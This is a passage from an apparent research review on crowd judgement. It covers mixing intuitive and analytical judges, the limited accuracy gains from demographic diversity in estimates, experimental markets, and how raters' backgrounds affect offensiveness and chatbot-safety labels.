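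| | Analytical | Intuitive | No instructions | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Historical dates (years)** | | | | |
| One person | 190 | 203 | 186 | 197 |
| Crowd of 48 | 88 | 82 | 79 | 52 |
| **Football (percentage points)** | | | | |
| One person | 21.0 | 18.9 | 17.8 | 19.9 |
| Crowd of 31 | 15.9 | 14.3 | 15.7 | 10.5 |
| **Body weights (pounds)** | | | | |
| One person | 31.6 | 39.5 | 33.6 | 35.6 |
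| Crowd of 30 | 27.2 | 33.5 | 28.8 | 19.8 |

*Average error in Keck and Tang's experiments. Mixed crowds are half analytical and half intuitive.*

The mixed crowds had the smallest error in all three experiments. Their advantage grew with crowd size, as expected from the formula for shared error. On the historical dates, mixed pairs beat analytical pairs by only 8 years, which could have been due to chance. Mixed crowds of 48 beat analytical ones by 35 years, with a 95% confidence interval from 15 to 56.

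The errors were also less correlated between groups than within them. On the dates, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.18 for two analytical judges, 0.07 for two intuitive judges and −0.03 for one of each. For football, the figures were 0.79, 0.83 and 0.41.

In the photograph experiment, the intuitive judges individually missed by about 8 lb (25%) more than the analytical ones, yet adding them still helped. Under the rule for a weaker judge set out earlier, averaging an intuitive judge's estimate with an analytical judge's is better than using the analytical judge's alone, as long as the two judges' errors correlate at less than about 0.57.

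The football crowds forecast poorly, even when mixed. Keck and Tang also calculated the crowds' Brier scores, using Brier's original formula, in which lower is better. The mixed crowd of 31 scored 0.69, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the others, but giving each of the three possible results an equal chance in every match would have scored 0.67.

### How a mixed crowd can beat both halves

A crowd made up half of intuitive judges and half of analytical ones can do better than an equally large crowd of either kind. Averaging many answers to a question cancels most individual errors, leaving mostly the error that people with the same thinking style share. Suppose an event took place in 1800, and the intuitive judges' average answer is 1880 while the analytical judges' average is 1740. These averages miss by 80 and 60 years, but in opposite directions, so an evenly mixed crowd answers 1810 and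 misses by only 10.

If the analytical average had been 1860, both groups would have guessed too late. The mixed crowd would have answered 1870, which is better than the intuitive crowd but worse than the analytical one. When both groups err on the same side, the mixed crowd's error is always midway between theirs. Over a series of questions, a large mixed crowd can therefore beat both pure crowds only if the errors shared within each mode often fall on opposite sides of the correct answer.

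The size of the improvement shows how much bracketing there must have been, with the groups erring on opposite sides of the truth. If they had always erred on the same side, the mixed crowd would have missed the historical dates by about 85 years, midway between the groups' own errors of 88 and 82, but it missed by 52. For the photographs, it would have missed by about 30 lb, but it missed by 20.

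Some of these opposite errors may have been constant biases. Half the pairs in a large mixed crowd combine an intuitive judge with an analytical one, so for football the average error correlation in such a crowd was about 0.61, compared with 0.81 in the pure crowds. By the formula for shared error, this lower correlation would reduce the typical miss by about 13%, but the actual reduction was 30%. A correlation only measures whether two people's errors rise and fall together from match to match. If intuitive judges always underestimated the chance of a draw and analytical judges always overestimated it, averaging would cancel the two biases, but the correlation would not reflect them. An organiser with past results could subtract such biases without recruiting a second kind of judge.

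### Reasons for caution

In the photograph experiment, averaging the estimates of two analytical judges reduced the error by only 7%, from 31.6 lb to 29.5 lb. Averaging an analytical judge's estimate with an intuitive judge's gave an error of 24.8 lb, 30% below that of a single person drawn from either group. If errors follow bell curves centred on zero, these figures imply a correlation of about 0.7 between the errors of two judges in the same mode and almost none between those of judges in different modes. This is surprising because a loose coat that hides somebody's build ought to mislead intuitive and analytical judges alike, and it is hard to see why a change of instructions would remove nearly all the error that people share when they look at the same picture.

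Independent replication would settle whether the effect is this large, but no direct replication seems to have been published. Keck and Tang's own third experiment reproduced the main finding with new people and a new task. But all three experiments used the same pair of instructions, and the intuitive group always had less time as well as different instructions, so the results can't show whether the time limit alone would have produced the effect.

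Keck and Tang acknowledge that they did not observe how people reached their answers, such as which rules they applied or what information they used. They also point out that everyday judgements often lie between pure intuition and pure analysis. They propose comparing their mixed crowds with crowds in which each person uses both intuition and analysis, and testing whether one person could benefit from combining an intuitive judgement with an analytical one.

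Critics have questioned dual-process theory. Keren and Schul argued in 2009 that its concepts are unclear and that it may predict little. In 2011, Kruglanski and Gigerenzer argued that intuitive and deliberate judgements often follow the same simple rules. Keck and Tang reply that analytical judgements should still rely on complex rules more often than intuitive ones do. Their practical result requires only that the two sets of instructions lead to different mistakes, so it doesn't depend on people having two separate mental systems.

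Mixing intuitive and analytical judges should also work badly where intuition is much less accurate than analysis, and Keck and Tang give formal logic as an example. Suppose half of a crowd thought analytically and solved the bat-and-ball problem, answering 5 cents, while the other half thought intuitively and gave the tempting answer of 10 cents. The crowd's mean would be 7.5 cents, and all of its error would come from the intuitive half.

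People who judge by intuition may also be more likely to copy others. *How do Cognitive Processes regulate the Wisdom and Madness of Crowds?* (Kommol and Lettl, 2022) reports a pilot experiment with 80 people in which intuitive processing made individuals less accurate and more inclined to move towards other people's answers. The strength of these effects depended on the quality of those answers. The pilot was small and a larger trial was planned, but the results give an organiser who mixes thinking styles one more reason to keep members' answers hidden from each other until everyone has finished.

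### Selecting people instead of instructing them

Keck and Tang's participants thought intuitively or analytically because the experimenters told them to. Their experiments don't show that a panel would gain from recruiting some people who describe themselves as intuitive and others who describe themselves as reflective. A habitually intuitive person with plenty of time and a large bonus at stake may analyse the problem, and two reflective people may reflect in different ways. Instructions are also easier to try than recruitment, because an organiser can give one set to half of an existing panel and a different set to the other half.

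The closest test of selecting people by trait used many traits besides thinking style. In *Modularity and composite diversity affect the collective gathering of information online*, Pescetelli, Rutherford and Rahwan (2021) profiled 193 people on 29 traits, including age, politics, recent travel and performance on the Cognitive Reflection Test. They then had the participants forecast eight geopolitical events, first from what they already knew, then after searching online, and finally after a group discussion.

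Before the search, forecasts were as closely correlated between people with different profiles as between people with similar ones. After it, the more two people's profiles differed, the less similar their forecasts were (the correlation between difference in profile and similarity of forecasts was −0.39). People with similar profiles may have found similar pages, or drawn similar conclusions from them. This fits Broomell and Budescu's finding that shared evidence usually contributes more to agreement than shared ways of weighing it. But these participants differed mainly in ethnicity, culture and politics, so the result is only weak evidence about the effect of thinking style alone.

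Pescetelli and colleagues also put people into discussion groups of about 25 or about 5, with either similar or dissimilar members. They combined the forecasts that members gave privately after the discussion and scored the result on the doubled Brier scale, where lower is better. According to their statistical model, large groups scored 0.16 with similar members and 0.09 with dissimilar ones. Small groups did better with similar members, scoring 0.07 compared with 0.10 for dissimilar ones. This evidence is weak, because there was only one large group of each kind and the effects of variety were no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they had run.

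Ishani Aggarwal, Anita Woolley and colleagues found that teams working on tasks together did best with a moderate mixture of cognitive styles, meaning preferences for thinking in words, pictures or spatial diagrams. These styles are different from open-mindedness or reliance on intuition. Teammates who think very differently have trouble understanding one another and coordinating, but a team whose members all think alike has few approaches to choose from. Members of a panel who judge separately don't need to coordinate, so there is no reason to expect a moderate mixture to be best for them too.

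## Does demographic variety make factual estimates more accurate?

Some organisations recruit for demographic variety in the hope of getting variety of judgement, because age, sex, ethnicity and politics are quicker to find out than thinking style, which takes a questionnaire to measure. De Oliveira and Nisbett (2018) tested this approach for numerical estimates in *Demographically diverse crowds are typically not much wiser than homogeneous crowds*. They found that a small mixed crowd can outperform a homogeneous one only if social identity predicts people's estimates, its effect is at least moderate in size, and the groups' average estimates fall on opposite sides of the true value.

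### Two groups with different biases

An organiser needs ten estimates of some quantity and can recruit from group A, group B or both. Within each group, estimates scatter independently around the group's average with a standard deviation of 20, so averaging ten of them leaves a noise variance of 400 / 10 = 40. Group A's average is 6 too high and group B's is 4 too low. A crowd's expected squared error is its squared bias plus its noise variance:

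Ten people from A: 6² + 40 = 76

Ten people from B: (−4)² + 40 = 56

Five people from each: 1² + 40 = 41

The mixed crowd's bias is only 1, the average of +6 and −4. If group B's average were 4 too high instead of 4 too low, the mixed crowd's bias would be 5 and its expected squared error 65. That error is still lower than for ten people from A, but recruiting only from B would reduce it further.

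In both versions the two single-group crowds have an average error of 66. The mixed crowd improves on that by 25 in the first version and by 1 in the second. For any biases a and b, the gain over the average single-group crowd is

(a² + b²) / 2 − ((a + b) / 2)² = (a − b)² / 4

or a quarter of the squared difference in bias. This is never negative, so if the groups are equally noisy, an organiser who can't tell which one is less biased loses nothing on average by mixing them. But the gain shrinks quickly as the groups become more alike. Halving the difference between them cuts it to a quarter.

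It is harder for the mixed crowd to beat the better group. As with intuitive and analytical judges, the two groups must err in opposite directions, and the larger bias must be less than three times the smaller. With biases of +9 and −2, the mixed crowd would be 3.5 too high and have an expected squared error of 52, compared with 44 for group B alone.

The difference of 10 in the first version is half a standard deviation, which psychologists conventionally call a medium effect. Estimates from groups that far apart still overlap a great deal. If one person from each group gives an estimate, the person from group A gives the higher one only about 64% of the time.

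Errors that both groups share don't change the gain from mixing, but they make it a smaller share of the total error. If everybody's estimates were 15 higher, the biases would be +21 and +11, and mixing would still reduce the error by 25. But the average single-group crowd would have an error of 321, so the reduction would be 8% instead of 38%.

### Seven surveys

De Oliveira and Nisbett used simulations to work out the three conditions and used seven surveys to see how often real judgements meet them. University of Michigan's *Diversity only marginally boosts accuracy of group's predictions* (2018) describes nine judgement tasks. Participants predicted, among other things, the score of a football game between rivals, the votes for presidential candidates, opinions on political statements, and ratings of two dozen books. Even the questions about opinions are factual, because the researchers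 could check the predictions against what people had said. The researchers compared groups such as liberals and conservatives, women and men, and fans of the two football teams.

The researchers then formed crowds of eight randomly chosen participants and averaged each crowd's estimates. According to *The value of maintaining diversity when selecting experts* (Baars, 2021), a bachelor's thesis that builds on the study, a homogeneous crowd had eight people from one group and a mixed crowd had four from each of two groups. The two kinds of crowd were almost equally accurate. Mixed crowds were sometimes better, but typically by a very small margin. The surveys rarely met all three conditions.

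One reason is that estimates varied more within groups than between them, as Baars reports, so a crowd of eight liberals already contained plenty of disagreement. Mixing groups could still help, because averaging estimates from a single group reduces the effect of their disagreement but not the group's bias. But for mixing to help, the groups' averages have to fall on opposite sides of the truth, and the difference between them has to be large compared with the error that everybody shares.

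Baars also tested demographic variety in a survey of 162 people, mixing one characteristic at a time. Estimates in the mixed samples were not significantly less correlated than those in the homogeneous ones. Choosing a mixed sample from people who had already shown some skill did not beat choosing the most skilled people regardless of background. A survey of this size could easily miss a small gain, so it mainly rules out a large one.

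Identity does predict judgement on some questions. *Citizen Forecasts of the 2008 U.S. Presidential Election* reports a survey in which more than 19,000 people estimated the probability that each candidate would win particular states. Partisans gave their own candidate better chances, though less so if they were educated or good with numbers. These biases balanced out across the sample, and the combined forecasts were more accurate than those of the prediction market Intrade and the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight. A panel drawn from one party would have had no opposing bias to offset its own.

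Data Colada, a blog about behavioural research, describes a similar pattern in estimates about grocery shopping. For every product, people who bought it gave a higher estimate than people who didn't. Even so, the average of everyone's estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the true figures. That correlation doesn't show that the true figures fell between the two groups' estimates, because estimates that were all ten points too high could correlate just as strongly. In both examples, the characteristic that shifted people's estimates was closely tied to the question. Whether someone buys detergent predicts their estimate of detergent sales better than their age or sex does.

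### What people expect of a mixed crowd

The small differences surprised De Oliveira Chen and Nisbett, who then asked other people to guess how different groups had answered some of the earlier questions (*Overestimating the wisdom of socially diverse crowds*). On Mechanical Turk, 201 people guessed what liberals and conservatives had predicted for candidates in Ohio's presidential primary, and 201 guessed what Ohio State and Michigan fans had predicted for a game between their teams. At a festival, 64 people guessed what women and men would predict about attendance at a female folk act's concert.

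Participants overestimated how much identity affected the answers. Asked whether a crowd of similar people or a mixed crowd would be more accurate, or whether there would be little difference, most chose the mixed crowd (58% on politics, 56% on sport and 84% on the concert). Only 18%, 17% and 10% correctly answered that the two would be about equally accurate.

Their own stereotypes did not justify this confidence. The researchers treated the imagined answers as real, built crowds of 36 from them (16 for the concert) and repeated this 1,000 times.

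| Prediction | Error of one-group crowds | Error of mixed crowds |
|---|---|---|
| Ted Cruz's share of the vote | 28.85 | 28.87 |
| Hillary Clinton's share of the vote | 14.42 | 14.37 |
| Ohio State's points | 12.86 | 12.69 |
| Michigan's points | 11.05 | 10.99 |
| Concert attendance | 8.39 | 6.37 |

*Errors the crowds would have made if each group had answered as participants imagined. Votes and attendance are in percentage points.*

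Mixing would have made a noticeable difference only for the concert, where it would have cut the error by about a quarter. On the Cruz question, the combined estimate of the imagined liberals and conservatives was off by almost 29 percentage points. People seem to have concluded that averaging would cancel the groups' errors because the groups think differently, without asking whether the truth lay between the two groups' estimates.

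### Twins and jars of sweets

A more recent paper reports a benefit from genetic variety. In *Genetically-diverse crowds are wiser*, Barneron, Yaniv and colleagues (2024) asked young Israeli twins to estimate from photographs how many sweets were in each of nine jars. The first study had 316 participants with an average age of about 12, and the second had 286 with an average age of 16½. Each twin answered alone, and the most accurate participant won $55.

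The researchers then paired every participant with every other participant in the same category and averaged the two estimates. Some of these pairs were co-twins and the rest were unrelated. If unrelated pairs did better, the cause could be different genes or different homes, so they compared identical twins with same-sex fraternal twins. They assumed that both kinds of twins share their upbringing to a similar degree. Identical twins share virtually all their genetic variation, while fraternal twins share about half, so if genes matter, the advantage of unrelated pairs over co-twins should be larger among identical twins.

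| Category of twins | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Fraternal, same sex | 0.06 | −0.09 |
| Fraternal, different sexes | −0.02 | −0.02 |

*Advantage of unrelated pairs over co-twins, in standard deviations of pair error.*

Among identical twins, unrelated pairs were more accurate than twin pairs in both studies. Their estimates were further apart, less correlated and more likely to fall on either side of the truth, as the theory of shared error predicts. But the advantage was small, at 0.11 standard deviations. If pair errors follow bell curves, a random unrelated pair is more accurate than a random pair of identical twins about 53% of the time.

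The evidence that genes are responsible is also mixed. After the researchers matched pairs by sex, the difference between identical and fraternal twins was clear in the second study (p = 0.009) but not in the first (p = 0.141). Half of the difference in the second study came from fraternal co-twins doing better than unrelated pairs, which genetic variety can't explain. The tests were one-sided, counting only results in the predicted direction. By the same standard, the second study's evidence that fraternal co-twins beat unrelated pairs was about as strong as the first study's evidence that identical co-twins did worse.

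Even if the genetic effect is real, it shows only that identical twins make a slightly redundant pair. Fraternal twins, who share about half their genetic variation and grew up together, were already different enough that replacing one with a stranger brought no consistent benefit. Barneron and colleagues did not compare ethnic groups, nationalities or ancestries, so the study doesn't show that a panel would gain by recruiting from several of them. In a press release, *Research demonstrates genetically diverse crowds are wiser* (2024), Barneron nevertheless said the findings underline the importance of "embracing diversity in all its forms".

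### Markets whose traders could see one another

Much larger effects have appeared where people interact. In *Ethnic diversity deflates price bubbles*, Levine, Apfelbaum and colleagues (2014) set up 30 experimental stock markets with six traders each, some in Southeast Asia and some in North America. They randomly assigned people trained in business or finance to 16 homogeneous markets, where everyone belonged to the locally dominant ethnic group, and 14 diverse markets, which included at least one trader from an ethnic minority.

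The six traders sat in a waiting room, where they could see who else was taking part. Each then went to a separate cubicle and received all the information needed to calculate the stocks' true value. They answered questions about ten hypothetical situations, such as how much they would pay for a stock in round six, and then traded for real money over ten rounds. Everyone could see all the offers and completed sales on a screen, but not who had made them.

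Prices in the diverse markets fitted the true values 58% better. On a scale where 1 is a perfect fit, the diverse markets scored about 0.30 higher at both sites. The 58% is a relative improvement in fit, not a 58% reduction in pricing errors. Traders in homogeneous markets were more likely to accept other people's offers, especially offers above the true value, and their markets crashed more severely when bubbles burst. They also appeared to share more of their error, though this result was not quite statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.068).

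Levine and colleagues attribute the bubbles to misplaced confidence. People tend to trust the decisions of others from their own ethnic group, so traders in a homogeneous market see a high price and assume somebody had a good reason to pay it. On this account, the presence of minority traders makes everyone check more carefully, even if those traders have no special knowledge. *Hidden figures*, a philosophical paper about diversity in science, points out that the traders knew their market was mixed but not who had made any particular offer. They could not have singled out minority traders' offers for suspicion, so any extra caution must have applied to every offer.

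*Information elaboration and epistemic effects of diversity* suggests another explanation, that mixed markets might do better because their traders make more use of the information in prices. Traders start with different opinions of what a stock is worth and reveal them through the prices they offer. Others can combine those opinions with their own and make new offers, and the process repeats. The experiment can't easily separate this explanation from the first, since a trader who thinks harder about prices would also reject more of the inflated ones.

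In *Ethnic diversity and price bubbles*, the finance professor Jayanth Varma (2014) doubts that ethnic variety was the cause. Every diverse market contained minority traders and no homogeneous market did, so the experiment can't separate the effect of mixing from the effect of having minority traders. Minority students who choose finance may be unusually talented. Varma also notes that the homogeneous markets in Southeast Asia priced more accurately than the diverse ones in North America. The sites therefore differed more than the mixed and homogeneous markets did, which suggests that who the traders are matters a great deal. Levine and colleagues think the sites differed because of education.

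People assigned to diverse and homogeneous markets did equally well on the questions they answered before trading, which partly answers Varma. But those questions were hypothetical and unpaid, so they may have missed differences in trading skill. A better test would be to run markets made up entirely of minority traders. These should price at least as well as the mixed markets if minority traders were simply more skilled, but have bubbles as large as those in the other homogeneous markets if mixing was the cause.

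The same team repeated the experiment in North America, using the same procedure with different ethnic groups, and found an effect of about the same size. This makes it less likely that the result was due to chance, but both sites had the design that Varma criticises. The sample included 180 traders and 2,022 sales, but traders in the same market influence one another's prices, so only the 30 markets can be treated as independent.

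### Why separate estimates give a different result

De Oliveira and Nisbett formed their crowds by computer after everybody had answered, so nobody's estimate could depend on who else was in the crowd. Mixing demographic groups could help only by combining errors that people had already made. In Levine and colleagues' study, traders watched one another's offers for ten rounds, so the mix could change how they all behaved. The studies tested different effects, so both results can be right.

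The market experiment also included a small test of separate judgements. Traders answered the hypothetical questions alone, and the researchers measured how close their answers were, in aggregate, to the true values. Mixed and homogeneous groups did equally well, as de Oliveira and Nisbett's surveys would suggest. The traders had already seen one another in the waiting room, so knowing that the group was mixed did not improve their solitary answers either. Mixed and homogeneous groups differed only when traders could react to other people's prices.

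Levine and colleagues cite an experiment in which students read the material more thoroughly beforehand if they expected to join a racially diverse discussion group. They also cite research finding that diverse juries deliberated longer, considered a wider range of perspectives and made fewer inaccurate statements. They identify friction as the common factor and acknowledge its drawbacks, since ethnic diversity at work is associated with more conflict as well as more innovation.

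Homogeneous groups do not always become less accurate when their members influence one another. *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds* found that crowds' accuracy was robust to partisan bias, although theories of polarisation predict that people who communicate only with members of their own party will become more extreme and less accurate. Variety can also encourage conformity, as Navajas, Armand and colleagues (2022) reported in *Diversity of opinions promotes herding in uncertain crowds*, where discussion groups herded more when their members' opinions varied more. They studied variety of opinion, not ethnicity, so their finding doesn't contradict the market result, but it makes it hard to defend a general rule that variety prevents herding.

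Background may also affect where people look for evidence. In Pescetelli and colleagues' experiment, forecasts varied with people's profiles only after an online search, although the search did not make the forecasts more accurate, according to an earlier version of the study, *Multi-trait diversity of online groups improves geo-political forecasting accuracy*. A mix of backgrounds might therefore help a panel more when its members do their own research than when they all look at the same photograph, but only if some of them find useful evidence.

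When panel members judge separately from the same material, demographic variety probably improves accuracy only slightly. Telling half the members to judge by intuition and half by analysis produced a much larger gain in Keck and Tang's experiments. Demographic variety matters more when a panel has to represent people's views, such as when it rates remarks for offensiveness or safety.

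## How does background affect ratings that have no agreed right answer?

A panel rating something subjective, such as how offensive an insult is, can misreport opinion if it leaves out one group, no matter how carefully its members answer. Companies collect such ratings to train software that filters abusive posts and to check chatbots for harmful replies. Most of these projects ask only three to five people about each item, so the result depends heavily on who those people are.

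### Who finds which remarks offensive?

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans how offensive and how racist they found 15 social media posts. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five were in African American English (a set of dialects common among Black Americans), and five contained swear words not aimed at any group. The participants also answered questionnaires about their beliefs.

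| Characteristic of the rater | Association with finding anti-Black posts offensive | Share of the variation between raters |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | r = −0.51 | 26% |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | r = 0.45 | 20% |
| Belief in unrestricted speech | r = −0.39 | 16% |
| Conservative politics | r = −0.37 | 14% |
| Being a woman rather than a man | 0.32 standard deviations higher | 2% |
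| Being Black rather than white | 0.30 standard deviations higher | 1% |

*The shares are calculated from the effect sizes. They overlap, so they cannot be added up.*

Beliefs predicted the ratings much better than race or gender did, partly because the belief questionnaires measure nearly the same thing as the ratings. Somebody who denies that racial inequality exists is less likely to object to a post that mocks it. Race also accounted for little of the variation because only 13% of the participants were Black. With equal numbers of Black and white participants, the same gap between their ratings would account for about 2% of the variation.

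Conservatives found the anti-Black posts less offensive than liberals did, but found the swearing more offensive (r = 0.17). In a follow-up study with 173 raters and 571 posts, they also rated posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist. Sap and colleagues had expected white raters to judge that dialect more harshly than Black raters did, but found no clear difference. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), raters further to the right were slightly more likely to label posts about American elections as hate speech (r ≈ 0.14). An organiser therefore can't describe a group as strict or lenient without saying what its members are rating.

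In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 Americans of varied age and ethnicity judge the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations, in which people had tried to provoke the chatbot into unsafe replies. Each rater answered 16 questions about possible harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems, and a single "yes" counted as a vote for "unsafe". After the researchers excluded 19 raters for poor work, the other 104 called a conversation unsafe 33% of the time, safe just over 60% of the time, and were otherwise unsure.

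Aroyo and colleagues concluded that some demographic characteristics influence perceptions of safety more than others. They also found that, among ethnic groups, Latine raters agreed with one another the most by one measure and white raters did by two others, so the ranking depends on how agreement is measured. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) looked for the sources of polarised ratings in several datasets, including a larger set of DICES conversations rated in India and the United States. Ethnicity and gender consistently contributed to polarisation, while the effect of age varied across datasets.

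In *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, Sang and Stanton (2021) asked 170 people to judge one hateful post and one neutral post against 39 statements, such as "This post encourages violence." They reduced the statements to a 13-item scale with five dimensions, then tested whether different kinds of people used it in the same way. Raters older and younger than 33 used it differently, as did those with high and low scores on each of five personality traits, though it is easy to read too much into these results.

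However, the age groups did not differ clearly in how the statements related to the five dimensions, or in their baseline answers to each statement. They differed in how much their answers varied around the common pattern, mainly on violence and groundless accusations. Sang and Stanton conclude that age and personality substantially influenced labelling, but their tests don't show that older people find hate speech more or less hateful. The sample was also uneven, with 143 of the 170 people in the youngest age group, and two posts can't represent hate speech in general.

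### Dividing up the variation

A mixed-effects model estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from background. It treats each rating as a sum:

rating = overall average + item + group + person + remainder

Suppose people rate remarks from 0 (harmless) to 4 (very offensive), and the average rating is 2.0. One remark usually gets ratings 1.2 above average, women give ratings 0.1 above average, and a woman called Dana usually gives ratings 0.6 below other women's. The model predicts that Dana will rate this remark 2.0 + 1.2 + 0.1 − 0.6 = 2.7. If she rates it 3, the remainder is 0.3.

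When many people each rate many items, the model can estimate all these parts at once, along with how much each one varies. Suppose the variance is 0.60 between items, 0.03 between groups, 0.27 between people in the same group, and 0.60 in the remainder. Group membership then explains 0.03 / 1.50 = 2% of the total variation, but 0.03 / 0.30 = 10% of the variation between people. Some published percentages are based on total variation and others on variation between people, so readers need to check which base a study uses.

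*Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (2024) found that raters' recorded characteristics explained between 1.4% and 10.6% of the total variation in each of ten collections of subjective ratings. Such characteristics explained more than 70% of the variation in an American election survey, so the low figures can't be attributed to a method that is unable to detect large effects.

*Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) found that adding demographic characteristics to a model of safety ratings improved its fit in all but two of the paper's datasets. On average, however, these characteristics explained only about 5% of the variation in how strict raters were.

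The remainder is often large, and not all of it is carelessness. Dana may be relaxed about swearing but dislike jokes about religion, which neither her average strictness nor the remark's average score can capture. *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) separated such personal reactions from other noise in ratings of emojis that language models had chosen for sentences. The raters' general strictness accounted for 29% of the variation, their reactions to particular items for 23%, the items themselves for 7%, and unexplained noise for 33%. These shares are rough because there were only three raters, but they show why a small panel's result can depend on who is on it. For two of the three raters, leaving that person out changed which language model came top.

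### Fifty ratings from one person

A model that ignores differences between individual raters can make a chance difference between groups look real. In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens (2023) collected 13,036 offensiveness ratings of Reddit comments from 262 people, about 50 each. Their model allowed for differences between comments but not between raters. On a five-point scale, Black raters gave scores 0.18 higher than the comparison group and Hispanic raters gave scores 0.41 lower, and both gaps were highly significant.

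In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) repeated this analysis and then added a term for each rater. The estimated gaps between demographic groups hardly changed, but their margins of error grew to about three and a half times their former size, so none of the previously significant demographic effects remained statistically significant.

| Gap from the comparison group | Without a term for each rater | With a term for each rater |
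|---|---|---|
| Black raters | 0.18 ± 0.04 (p < 0.001) | 0.19 ± 0.16 (p = 0.24) |
| Hispanic raters | −0.41 ± 0.08 (p < 0.001) | −0.40 ± 0.28 (p = 0.16) |

*Estimates with their standard errors, in points on a five-point scale.*

The cause is the same redundancy that limits a panel whose members share their errors. If one Hispanic rater happens to be lenient, all 50 of that person's ratings will be low, and a model that treats them as independent counts them as 50 separate pieces of evidence that Hispanic raters are lenient. The growth in the standard errors implies that each person's 50 ratings provided about as much information on group differences as four independent ratings would have. Recruiting more people would have improved the estimates far more than asking the same people to rate more comments.

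The corrected analysis does not show that the groups agree. The data for Black raters fit a true gap of zero but also one of half a point, and 262 people are too few to tell which is right. Sap and colleagues' main study avoids this problem by averaging each person's ratings before comparing people.

Studies of sexism show a similar pattern for gender. In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), gender had no significant effect on labels once the model allowed for variation between raters and between tweets. *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes* (2024) found an effect of gender, but it disappeared after correction for the number of tests. It also found that raters who were more comfortable with social hierarchy or held more sexist beliefs labelled fewer texts as sexist.

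Maurer and colleagues also ran a much broader analysis, testing thousands of possible effects in four collections of ratings of hateful, toxic or offensive language. These included effects of the raters' characteristics, the wording of the texts, and combinations of the two. In two collections, no rater characteristic had a clear effect by itself. In a third, people who cared more about protecting the vulnerable gave different ratings. In the fourth, the clearest predictors were whether raters were happy to see the comment and whether they wanted it removed, which are almost restatements of the rating.

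Combinations of factors mattered more than single factors. For example, hateful words affected scores more strongly the older the raters were. Ratings of hate speech also differed more between age groups among people with strong political views than among moderates. According to Maurer and colleagues, earlier research on chatbot safety also found differences between groups defined by more than one trait, particularly race and gender. But these groups are often tiny, which makes estimates for them uncertain. In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023), the plausible values for some groups range from strongly negative to strongly positive.

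The method used by Maurer and colleagues is designed to shrink weak or uncertain effects towards zero, so it can miss small real ones. When they split the raters in one collection into two similar halves, they found only about half of the effects in both. An organiser should therefore hesitate before applying a pattern from one group of raters to another, even when the groups seem similar.

### Why a group's average says little about its members

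The average ratings of two groups can differ reliably even when a rater's group is a poor predictor of that person's ratings. In Sap and colleagues' study, Black participants gave the anti-Black posts an average offensiveness of 3.85 out of 5, and white participants gave them 3.59. If individual averages follow bell curves, a randomly chosen Black participant would have a higher average than a randomly chosen white participant only about 58% of the time. A bigger sample would give a more precise estimate of the gap but would not reduce the overlap between the groups.

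Inferring an individual's behaviour from a group's average is called the ecological fallacy. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested how much group membership helps to predict individual ratings. Using 111,780 toxicity ratings by 5,002 Americans, they trained three versions of a language model to predict how each person would rate comments that were not in that person's training data.

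The basic version had a separate component for each rater, trained on that person's other ratings. The second added components shared by everyone of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation. The third had the same extra components, but the researchers had shuffled people between groups at random. If knowing people's real groups helped predict their ratings, the second version should have predicted them better than the third.

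The differences between the three versions were not significant for any of the four characteristics. For gender, predictions for women had F1 scores (where 100 is perfect) of 62.2 with the basic version, 62.3 with real gender groups and 62.4 with random ones. For men, the scores were 68.0, 67.7 and 67.6.

Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, seem to have found the opposite using ratings from the same collection. They trained a language model to predict how offensive each person would find a comment, on a scale from 0 to 4, and varied the information they gave it about the rater.

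| Information given to the model | Average error |
|---|---|
| Comment only | 0.88 |
| Comment and demographics | 0.79 |
| Comment and survey answers | 0.79 |
| Comment, demographics and survey answers | 0.69 |

The survey asked what people read online, whether they had seen or been the target of toxic content, and whether they thought such content was a problem. These answers helped as much as demographics did, and the two together cut the error by 22%.

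The studies differ mainly in the basic models they used for comparison. Fleisig and colleagues' basic model had no information about the rater, so any detail could improve its predictions. Orlikowski and colleagues' basic model had already been trained on an average of about 17 ratings by each person, and with that much evidence of a rater's taste, knowing her gender adds little. Similarly, in the forecasting tournaments, traits were useful for choosing new forecasters, but track records soon became better guides. Background is most useful when an organiser hasn't seen an evaluator's past ratings.

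Two details make the fall to 0.69 weaker evidence for the influence of background. Fleisig and colleagues counted political stance and the importance of religion as demographics, although both are partly beliefs. They also found that more than 91% of the combinations of demographics and survey answers belonged to only one rater, so if the same people's ratings appeared in both the training and the test data, the model could have learned individual raters' habits. Giving the model an identity number for each rater did not help, but the researchers suspect that the model makes poor use of such numbers. Even the best version was off by 0.69 points on average.

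The Orlikowski result is also limited because the comments covered toxicity in general, and the researchers expect a rater's group to matter more for texts about that group. They also tested one characteristic at a time, which could hide combined effects like those Maurer and colleagues found.

### What a majority vote leaves out

Suppose 100 people judge whether a remark about a minority is harmful. Ten of them belong to that minority, and eight of those ten call the remark harmful. So do 20 of the other 90. In total, 28 of the 100 call it harmful, so the majority label is "not harmful", although 80% of the minority raters disagree with it.

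A typical small panel would miss this too. A panel of five drawn at random from these 100 people would include nobody from the minority 58% of the time, and a majority of the panel would call the remark harmful only 13% of the time. Adding more raters in the same proportions would not help, because a larger panel would be even more likely to reach a majority verdict of "not harmful".

Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, examined whose views the majority labels in real datasets match by measuring each rater's agreement with the majority. They used Cohen's kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For the label "disgust" in a collection of emotion ratings, 27 of 82 raters scored below 0.3. In a collection of judgements about whether texts were positive or negative, around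 450 of 1,481 raters scored similarly low.

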